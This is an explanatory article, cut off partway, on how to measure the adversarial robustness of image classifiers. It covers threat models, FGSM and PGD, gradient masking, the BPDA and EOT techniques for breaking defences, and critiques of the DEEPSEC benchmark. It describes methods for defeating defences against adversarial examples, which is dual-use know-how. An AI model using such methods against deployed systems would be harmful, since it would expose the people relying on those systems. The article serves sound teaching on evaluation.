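# Measuring whether a defence makes deep-learning models more robust to adversarial examples

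## What a robustness figure measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. A model that labelled the original correctly then gives the altered photograph a different label, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) defined the attacker's task as finding the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label, and a lot of later work has used this formulation.

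Researchers have since proposed many defences, meaning changes to a model, to its training or to the handling of its inputs that should make such attacks fail. A paper that proposes one usually reports two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after testers have tried every attack in the test on each image. Robust accuracy figures have often been unreliable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most proposed defences quickly turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and put the ratio at one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones.

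Testing against a deliberate attacker is a good way to find rare failures, as well as to assess security. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure, but an attacker searching for one may find it quickly.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes. ImageNet is by far the hardest of the three.

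### The threat model

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

A robustness figure depends on whether the attacker's goal is any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because, with a thousand classes, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is hardly a meaningful failure. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defender who wants to make a strong claim should argue that the model is robust to untargeted ones. In some applications, errors in one direction matter far more than errors in the other. The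 maker of a malware detector, for example, may care a lot about malicious programs that pass as benign and very little about the reverse.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the defended model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows less, and may see only the output labels or have a limited number of queries. Some black-box attackers use a transfer attack, in which they build adversarial examples on a different model and then try them on the target. The convention in the field is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle from cryptography that goes back to Kerckhoffs in 1883. The defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, in which case the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

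Defining the permitted change requires a measure of distance and a limit, which papers write as ε (epsilon). The two most common measures are l-infinity and l-2 distance. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l-2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual l-infinity limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The usual l-2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), for example, tests at both CIFAR-10 limits. The l-infinity limits used on ImageNet have varied more, from 2/255 to about 16/255 in the work discussed below.

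These limits describe different sets of images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 has made a change of l-2 length 1.74, far above an l-2 limit of 0.5. That l-2 limit would allow the attacker to change a single number by half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Two l-2 limits may also be in different units. Athalye and colleagues normalise l-2 distance by the number of pixels, so the l-2 limit of 0.005 in their results cannot be compared directly with the 0.5 above.

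Neither measure matches human perception or real attackers very well, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They argue, however, that it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and that a model which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The threat model also determines which attacks can refute a claim. If a paper claims that a defence is robust within an l-2 limit of 1.5, an attack that needs a larger l-2 change is informative but does not refute the claim.

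### Two formulas and a case with an exact answer

Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its correct label, D for the distance and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The first common definition of robustness is the worst-case loss within the limit, averaged over images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of images that some permitted change can spoil, and the remainder is the true robust accuracy. The second definition fixes no limit and asks for the size of the smallest successful change:

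$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

The two are closely related, since an image withstands every change within a limit exactly when its smallest successful change lies beyond that limit.

For a linear model, we can calculate exactly whether an attack within a given limit can succeed and the size of the smallest successful change. Take a classifier with three inputs and weights (2, −1, 3) that multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of ε can change each input by up to ε, and lowers the score most by moving every input the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. A limit of 0.05 lowers the score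 by at most 0.30, to 0.10, so no permitted change flips the answer. A limit of 0.08 allows a drop of 0.48, to −0.08, which flips it. The smallest successful change has size 0.4/6, or about 0.067. Under the l-2 distance, the length of the weight vector, √14 or about 3.74, replaces the sum of the absolute weights, and the smallest successful change is about 0.107.

Random noise is a poor substitute for this attack. If the attacker randomly adds or subtracts 0.08 in each of the three places, only one of the eight possible sign patterns changes the model's answer.

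*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain why images are so vulnerable. With n inputs, an average absolute weight of m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score can move by ε × m × n. The limit on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. The paper's linear classifier for telling a handwritten 3 from a 7 misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% under the exact worst-case attack at an l-infinity limit of 0.25.

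### Why a deep network has to be searched

Many deep networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive units has its own set of weights, so when a small change to the image switches some units, the best direction of attack may change. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports that in a small MNIST network with 4,804 units, about 546 on average could be either active or inactive when the change to the image was limited to 0.1. That allows up to 2 to the power of 546 combinations.

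Exact solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. For networks of ordinary size, testers in practice use an attack, which is a procedure that searches for a harmful change within the limit but may miss one that exists.

An attack that finds an adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack was not good enough to find it. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. Proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters a correct answer.

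Tjeng and colleagues could measure the gap directly on some small MNIST networks because their solver reached a definite answer for every test image. The table shows four networks of the same design, each trained for a different limit. PGD is a strong standard attack, described below.

| l-infinity limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
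| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

When the size of the change is limited to 0.1, the attack misses almost no vulnerable images. At a limit of 0.4, it misses enough of them to overstate robust accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, even on networks that weren't designed to obstruct it. The misses were concentrated among images whose smallest successful change was close to the limit.

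Work on the second formula suggests why. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the provably smallest changes for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and compared them with the changes found by a good attack. Where the solver finished, the attack was on average within about 12% of the true minimum under the l-infinity distance, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum and stopped there. In the worst cases, the gradient at the starting image pointed away from the smallest change, and taking random steps before the search did not help much.

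*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as L − L̂, where L is the true worst-case loss over the permitted inputs and L̂ is the loss that the attack reaches. The attack always returns a permitted input, so L̂ can never exceed L. Any error therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, whereas an ordinary test set can either overestimate or underestimate the true average loss.

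The error also differs between defences, which makes comparisons unreliable. Uesato and colleagues tested three ImageNet defences that had scored 75%, 36% and 15% under the attacks used in their original evaluations, at a limit of 2/255. Stronger attacks brought all three below 1%. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks reversed the ranking of two defences. PixelDefend, which cleans up the image before classifying it, had scored 75%, against 47% for adversarial training. Under the stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10%, while adversarial training stayed close to 47%. Athalye and colleagues, using different attacks in the same year, measured 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training.

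### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training a network uses the same calculation, but with respect to the network's weights instead of the image's pixels.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full limit in that direction:

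$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

This is the best possible attack on the three-input model above. On a deep network it may not be, because it uses only the slopes at the starting image, and the slopes generally change between there and the edge of the limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each point it reaches:

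$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back within the limit if a step goes too far. For the l-infinity distance, this means clipping each pixel. If a pixel began at 0.50 and the limit is 0.03, it must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, so a step from 0.52 to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. A second clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Testers usually start PGD from a random point within the limit, and often run it several times from different points because one run may get stuck where another does not.

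*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Its CIFAR-10 results show how much one network's measured accuracy can vary when only the test changes. Every figure except the first is for a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an undefended copy and transferred | 86.0% |
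| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained defended copy and transferred | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

If a paper reported only the second row, this network could appear almost immune to adversarial examples. The last row is the most informative because it is the lowest, but it is also an upper bound on the network's robustness.

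Mądry and colleagues suspected that the bound was fairly tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The exact results above qualify this conjecture, since PGD missed a fair number of adversarial examples at large limits even on small networks. PGD is still the usual starting point. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used it to measure robust accuracy on small clothing-image classifiers, with three random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit.

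### When the gradient is useless

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not help an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described it early on, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists some of the ways it can happen: the gradient may be tiny, noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Suppose a defender makes the three-input model round each input to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score of (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) is still 0.4, but the score now changes only in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. FGSM and PGD started from that input do not move it, so a test with them shows perfect robustness. Yet at a limit of 0.06 an attacker can submit (0.24, 0.56, 0.04), which the model rounds to (0.2, 0.6, 0.0) and scores at −0.2. The model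 would have withstood that limit without the rounding, so the defence made it less robust at that limit even though its test result improved.

Masking can be unintentional. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. A one-step white-box attack caused errors on 26.6% of test images. The same kind of attack, built on a different, undefended model and then transferred, caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker with full knowledge should never do worse than one without it, so the model's own gradients must have been misleading. These gradients were larger on average than those of the undefended version of the model. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the local slope poorly predicted the loss a short distance away.

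Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models that the defenders had chosen. Their techniques have become standard tools.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real model forwards, including that step, but replaces the step with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient backwards. Many defences clean up the image and return something close to the original, so the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. In the rounding example this gives back the gradient (2, −1, 3), and the attack finds (0.24, 0.56, 0.04) at once. The gradient is slightly wrong at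 every iteration, so BPDA often needs more iterations. The substitution should happen only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another was many times less effective.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for defences that use randomness, say by resizing or shifting each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages over draws, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

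$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Here t is one random transformation, and the attacker samples a new batch of them at every step. Averaging the gradient over 100 independent draws cuts its noise to a tenth but takes 100 times as much computation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for a different purpose, making objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled one 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

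An attacker can also work without the model's gradients. Uesato and colleagues estimated slopes by shifting all pixels a small distance in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two outputs. Because the shifts have a finite size, they can span the flat parts of a staircase-like function, where the exact gradient is zero. The drop from 75% to 0% for one of the ImageNet defences came from this line of work.

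### Adversarial training

The defence that held up in both of the 2018 re-examinations was adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers, where θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change to the image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

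The trainer works on the outer minimum by simulating the attacker, whose problem is the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The trainer then attacks the next batch using the updated weights. For a linear model, the inner maximum can be calculated without a search. The strongest attack reduces a margin of 0.4 to 0.4 − 6ε, and training increases that reduced margin. For a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true maximum is the right one for improving the weights. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

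Training with seven PGD steps per image takes roughly eight gradient computations per update instead of one. It also lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Small networks sometimes failed to learn anything when trained this way and gave every image the same label.

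Training against a one-step attack takes less compute, but it causes the masking that Tramèr and colleagues found. The model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that one-step attacks produce harmless changes. Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome at large perturbation limits, where networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD.

A proof on a very small scale shows that training against PGD can produce real robustness rather than a subtler version of the same trick. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used a verification solver to compare an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one on 35 cases that the solver could finish for both. The provably smallest successful change averaged 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can succeed with a smaller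 change in those cases, but the result doesn't prove anything about larger networks.

### Scoring several attacks together

No single attack is best on every model, so a careful evaluator uses several and must then combine the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten test images before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack leaves six images correct, so a paper that lists the attacks in separate rows will show 60% twice. But an attacker can choose a different method for each image. Only images 7 to 10 survive both attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

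In symbols, let c be 1 if the model classifies the attacked image a(x) correctly and 0 if it does not. The right order is to take the worst attack for each image first and to average afterwards:

$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \min_{a}\ c(a(x)) \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \min_{a}\ \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\ c(a(x))$$

The first expression can never be larger than the second, and readers can't calculate it from published averages. Two attacks that each leave six of ten images correct may leave anything from two to six correct when combined, depending on how many images both attacks fool, so testers have to record the outcome for each image. Carlini and colleagues add in their guide that, in practice, accuracy under the single most effective attack is often close to the combined figure. They still recommend the per-image score, partly because it avoids statements such as "defence A is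 better against attack X and defence B is better against attack Y".

Each random restart counts as a further attack on the same image, so an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every restart. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of images correctly under 40 steps of PGD with one start, and 90.4% with twenty. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many later papers use as their standard test, also counts an image as correct only if it survives all four.

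## DEEPSEC: thirteen defences tested with attacks made on another model

Papers that propose a defence choose their own attacks, networks and settings, which makes defences hard to compare. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tried to test many defences in the same way, using shared code for 16 attacks and 13 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Nicholas Carlini of Google began posting objections on the project's code page before the conference, and Ling and colleagues answered many of them.

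### The experiment and its conclusions

Eight of the attacks were untargeted and eight were targeted. Ten of the defences were meant to classify altered images correctly, and the other three were meant to detect them.

The team first trained an ordinary network, the "raw model", on each dataset. They picked clean images at random, ran the attacks on the raw model and saved the altered images. They then built a defended model for each defence and recorded how many of the saved images it classified correctly, counting only those that had fooled the raw model. Defences that retrain the network used the same architecture, batch size, optimiser and number of epochs (passes through the training data) as the raw model.

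On CIFAR-10, the network with PGD adversarial training correctly classified 83.7% of the examples from one attack and 61.2% of those from another. Naive adversarial training (NAT), a simpler method that trains on examples from a one-step attack, had the highest average accuracy across all attacks on that dataset. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less effective" against existing attacks, that none worked against every attack, and that defences that retrain the network usually did better than the rest. They told users on the project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, that the platform could determine whether a defended model resists current attacks.

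### Replayed attacks

DEEPSEC ran its attacks on another model, not on the defended models. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that this undermines the whole purpose of the evaluation. Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), one of the complaints on the code page, illustrates the problem with an imaginary computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware, written for ordinary machines, would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure against malware written for that order.

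The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from an undefended copy, but lost nearly half when PGD ran on it directly. DEEPSEC used only transferred examples, so it could not have measured the larger loss.

DEEPSEC described its setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", meaning that the attacker knows everything about the target model but does not know that anyone has added a defence. Replaying examples from the raw model fits that description, but not the usual meaning of a white-box test, in which the attack has direct access to the defended model even if it is not tailored to the defence. Carlini more accurately called the setting non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query and transfer-only.

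Carlini also suspected at first that the code could not run attacks on defended models. The authors replied that for most defences a user could swap the raw model's file for the defended one, and the complaint does not appear in the finished critique. Swapping the files would have made the test stronger, but still too weak for some defences. Many of the 13 contain steps without a useful gradient or mask their gradients in other ways, so a standard attack can fail on them for the reasons described in the previous section.

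### Averages over attacks and threat models

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average accuracy across the attacks. Suppose defence A keeps 90% accuracy under three attacks and 10% under a fourth, while defence B keeps 60% under all four. A has the higher average, 70% against 60%, but an attacker who can choose will use the fourth attack on A, which leaves it with at most 10%. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds six weak attacks that leave A at 90%, A's average rises to 82%, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

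This affected the study's ranking. NAT had the best average on CIFAR-10, but Carlini pointed out that it was less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every distance measure when attacks were run directly on the defences.

The DEEPSEC team replied to Carlini's *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019) by defending a "statistical" notion of security. They wrote that people reasonably consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither can withstand every attack. This argument could justify an average if a defender knew which attacks to expect and how often, for instance from careless attackers who run downloaded code. The average would then need to weight each attack by its expected frequency. DEEPSEC's weights reflected only how many attacks of each kind the team had included.

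The average also mixed attacks from different threat models. About 50% of the weight went to l-infinity attacks, 45% to l-2 attacks and 5% to l-0 attacks, which limit the number of pixels that change. A score of 60% therefore means that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a distance measure at random with those odds and then a random attack of that type, but real attackers don't choose attacks this way.

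Averaging also counts failures against attacks that a defence was not designed to stop. Mądry and colleagues designed PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity changes of up to about 0.031, yet DEEPSEC also scored it against l-0 and l-1 attacks (l-1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes). DEEPSEC objected that the method is more secure only within that limit and fails against an attacker who makes larger changes. That is true, but two defences can still be compared at a limit that both papers address. At 0.031, Carlini noted, PGD adversarial training keeps roughly 45% accuracy and PixelDefend 9%. These figures also show that Carlini exaggerated a little in writing that almost all the defences have 0% robustness to real attacks, though 9% is still too low to call "more or less effective". Carlini called it unfair to test a defence outside its stated threat model, and asked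 researchers who do this to say so explicitly.

### Limits large enough to erase the image

A perturbation limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. DEEPSEC used l-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, roughly three and six times the usual 8/255. Some of its other experiments used limits as high as 0.5 and 0.6. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey. At 0.6, a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can then replace the image with a faint version of a different one. No classifier can be robust under that limit, because an attacker can turn a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry into the same faint image.

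The objection is weaker for the smaller limits, because a limit of 0.1 does not automatically destroy an image's content. However, Carlini wrote in an unfinished draft of the critique that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with that much noise. Large limits make defences look worse and replaying attacks makes them look better, so a reader cannot correct the published scores by adjusting them all in the same direction.

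On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that an attacker was less likely to succeed when the limit on the size of the change was 0.6 than when it was 0.2. This should have alerted the team to a problem, because an attacker with the larger limit can still make the smaller change, so the best attack can never get worse as the limit grows. Carlini's draft attributes the result to FGSM, which takes a single full-sized step that can overshoot. The result therefore reflects how FGSM behaves with very long steps and gives little information about the models.

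### Two attacks counted over different images

Carlini found another problem in the table of accuracies for defended CIFAR-10 models. The table includes LLC, an attack that takes a single step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC, a much stronger attack that does the same in many smaller steps. Yet the defended models averaged 39.4% accuracy under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, and all but one were less accurate under LLC. A reader could easily conclude that LLC was the stronger attack.

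The percentages came from different numbers of images. Carlini's *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019) explains that LLC had fooled the raw model on only 134 of 1,000 images, and the team tested the defences on only those. ILLC had fooled the raw model on all 1,000. The counts for the network with PGD adversarial training are as follows.

| Attack | Examples replayed | Examples that fooled the defended model | Share of those replayed | Share of the original 1,000 |
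|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | about 52 | 38.8% | at least 5.2% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% | 16.3% |

ILLC produced about three times as many successful examples as LLC, although its percentage in the original table was less than half of LLC's. The selection also favours LLC because the 134 images on which this weak attack succeeded were probably easier to attack than most.

The 5.2% is a minimum because nobody tested the other 866 LLC examples on the defended model. LLC would need to succeed on 111 of them (12.8%) to match ILLC. That seems unlikely for examples that had failed on an undefended network, but the published data cannot rule it out.

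The authors replied that the table measured defences against examples that had already succeeded, and that a separate table compared the attacks fairly on the raw model. Carlini agreed that this was the correct reading, but expected people to misread the table anyway. All the defended models faced the same 134 LLC examples, so a reader can still use the table to compare two defences under LLC, as long as the claim is only about replayed examples. However, each defence's overall average gives the 134 LLC examples as much weight as the 1,000 ILLC examples. For PGD adversarial training, the plain average of the two accuracies is 72.5%, but the network classified 81.0% of the 1,134 examples correctly.

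### A weakened baseline

PGD adversarial training was the strongest defence known at the time, so it was the obvious baseline for the others. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Carlini listed three ways DEEPSEC departed from the original method. DEEPSEC mixed clean images into a training loss that should have used only adversarial ones, used a much smaller network than Mądry and colleagues had recommended, and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83.

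The authors admitted that they had mixed the losses "carelessly" and promised to fix the code. They doubted that the mistake had weakened the model, since an unaltered image also lies within the permitted limit. But PGD training concentrates on the worst image within the limit, and adding clean images shifts some of the weight away from it. Aleksander Mądry wrote in the discussion that his group had found models trained on a mixture to be less robust overall.

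DEEPSEC had a better argument for its choice of network size and training time. It gave every defence the same architecture and training settings, because comparing a large network with a small one might only measure the difference in size. Mądry accepted that this could be a fair design if the testers retuned each method's remaining settings for the smaller network, but he objected to drawing broad conclusions from a setting that might severely weaken one of the methods. The figure of 83 epochs comes from the original MNIST experiment, so it does not show that the CIFAR-10 network was undertrained by the same factor. The finished critique omits this qualification.

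Carlini suggested that these departures might explain why NAT beat PGD adversarial training, but did not report retraining a network to confirm it. Replaying attacks made on another model may be another cause. On these transferred examples, the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues was only 1.3 percentage points below its clean accuracy. When attacks are that weak, a ranking of defences may mostly follow clean accuracy, which PGD adversarial training tends to lower.

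### Attack code and variation between runs

Some of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM fooled the raw model 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled the same network 66% of the time. JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels, succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% with the code in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks.

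Carlini's draft describes an early check of FGSM. Carlini copied the trained network into a second software framework and confirmed that the copy gave the same predictions as the original, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. The CleverHans version of FGSM then fooled the copy 61% of the time, and the saved examples fooled the original network at the same rate. This rules out the network as the explanation and points to DEEPSEC's attack code.

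The evidence on two other attacks is less direct. DEEPSEC reported success rates of 75.6% for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, and 82.4% for PGD itself. Carlini contrasted these rates with the 100% reported in earlier work, but that figure came from other networks.

DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Carlini did not test whether other attacks vary as much, but if they do, the difference between single runs of two attacks has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and gaps of up to roughly 19 points could easily be chance. Chance would not explain the 52-point gap between FGSM and PGD, but it could explain the 6.8-point gap between PGD and the basic iterative method. The variation in FGSM's results is also suspiciously large, because FGSM makes no random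 choices and drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

Carlini examined four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each. He advised researchers not to use the platform to test defences until someone had checked the rest.

### What a transfer-only comparison can support

The main reply was that DEEPSEC states its non-adaptive setting at the start of its second section. The reply also questioned the use of adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, so its strength depends heavily on the designer's knowledge and skill, and nobody can prove that it is the best one available. This makes defences hard to compare. If an evaluator spends a month attacking one defence and a day attacking another, the ranking may partly reflect the difference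 in effort.

Replaying the same examples against every model does not remove the difficulty. The examples work best on models that behave like the raw model, so a defence can score well merely by behaving differently. The team could have run a fixed set of attacks directly on every defended model. This would not have found the best attack on each defence either, but adding direct attacks to the replayed ones can only bring measured robust accuracy closer to the true figure.

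A low score in a transfer-only study is good evidence against a defence if the perturbation limit is sensible, but a high score is only weak evidence that the defence would withstand attackers who can do more. Such a study can also compare defences against an attacker who has the undefended model but cannot see or query the defended one, as might happen when a company adds a private defence to a publicly available network. Even then, the result depends on the model used to build the attacks. Examples built on a defended copy of the network of Mądry and colleagues did far more damage to it than examples built on an undefended copy.

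Carlini accepted that such a study could be useful and suggested changes to DEEPSEC's wording. For example, the claim that most defences can resist "some adversarial attacks" would refer to "transfer-only attacks" instead. Carlini wanted this restriction stated in the abstract, introduction and conclusion as well as the second section. According to Carlini, by March 2019, two months before the critique was finished, a speaker at NDSS, another security conference, had already quoted the DEEPSEC paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

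## Thirteen published defences attacked again in 2020

The DEEPSEC team objected to adaptive attacks because their strength depends on who designs them. Two other studies, from 2018 and 2020, instead designed a separate attack for each defence, and most of the published robustness figures fell sharply.

### The 2018 study of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Of the seven defences that relied on masked gradients, only Defense-GAN kept much of its accuracy. It replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image a generative model can produce, and still classified 55% of attacked images correctly.

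The masking had three causes. Some defences used steps with no usable gradient, which BPDA dealt with, and some made random choices, which EOT dealt with. The rest ran a long clean-up loop on every image, and a gradient traced back through many repetitions can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient never has to pass through it.

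The two defences that survived, the method of Mądry and colleagues and cascade adversarial training, were both forms of adversarial training. The cascade method adds adversarial examples made on an earlier model to the training set. It kept 15% accuracy under attack at about half the usual perturbation limit, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%. It survived mainly because its original evaluation had already used a strong attack and found only 16%. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

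Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

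They warned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of gradient masking.

### How the 2020 study worked

Testing had improved by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether the newer defences' reported results were reliable, the team attacked 13 of them again, and all 13 did worse than originally claimed. The team found no analysis of adaptive attacks in four of the 13 papers, so "nearly all" slightly overstates the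 share in this sample.

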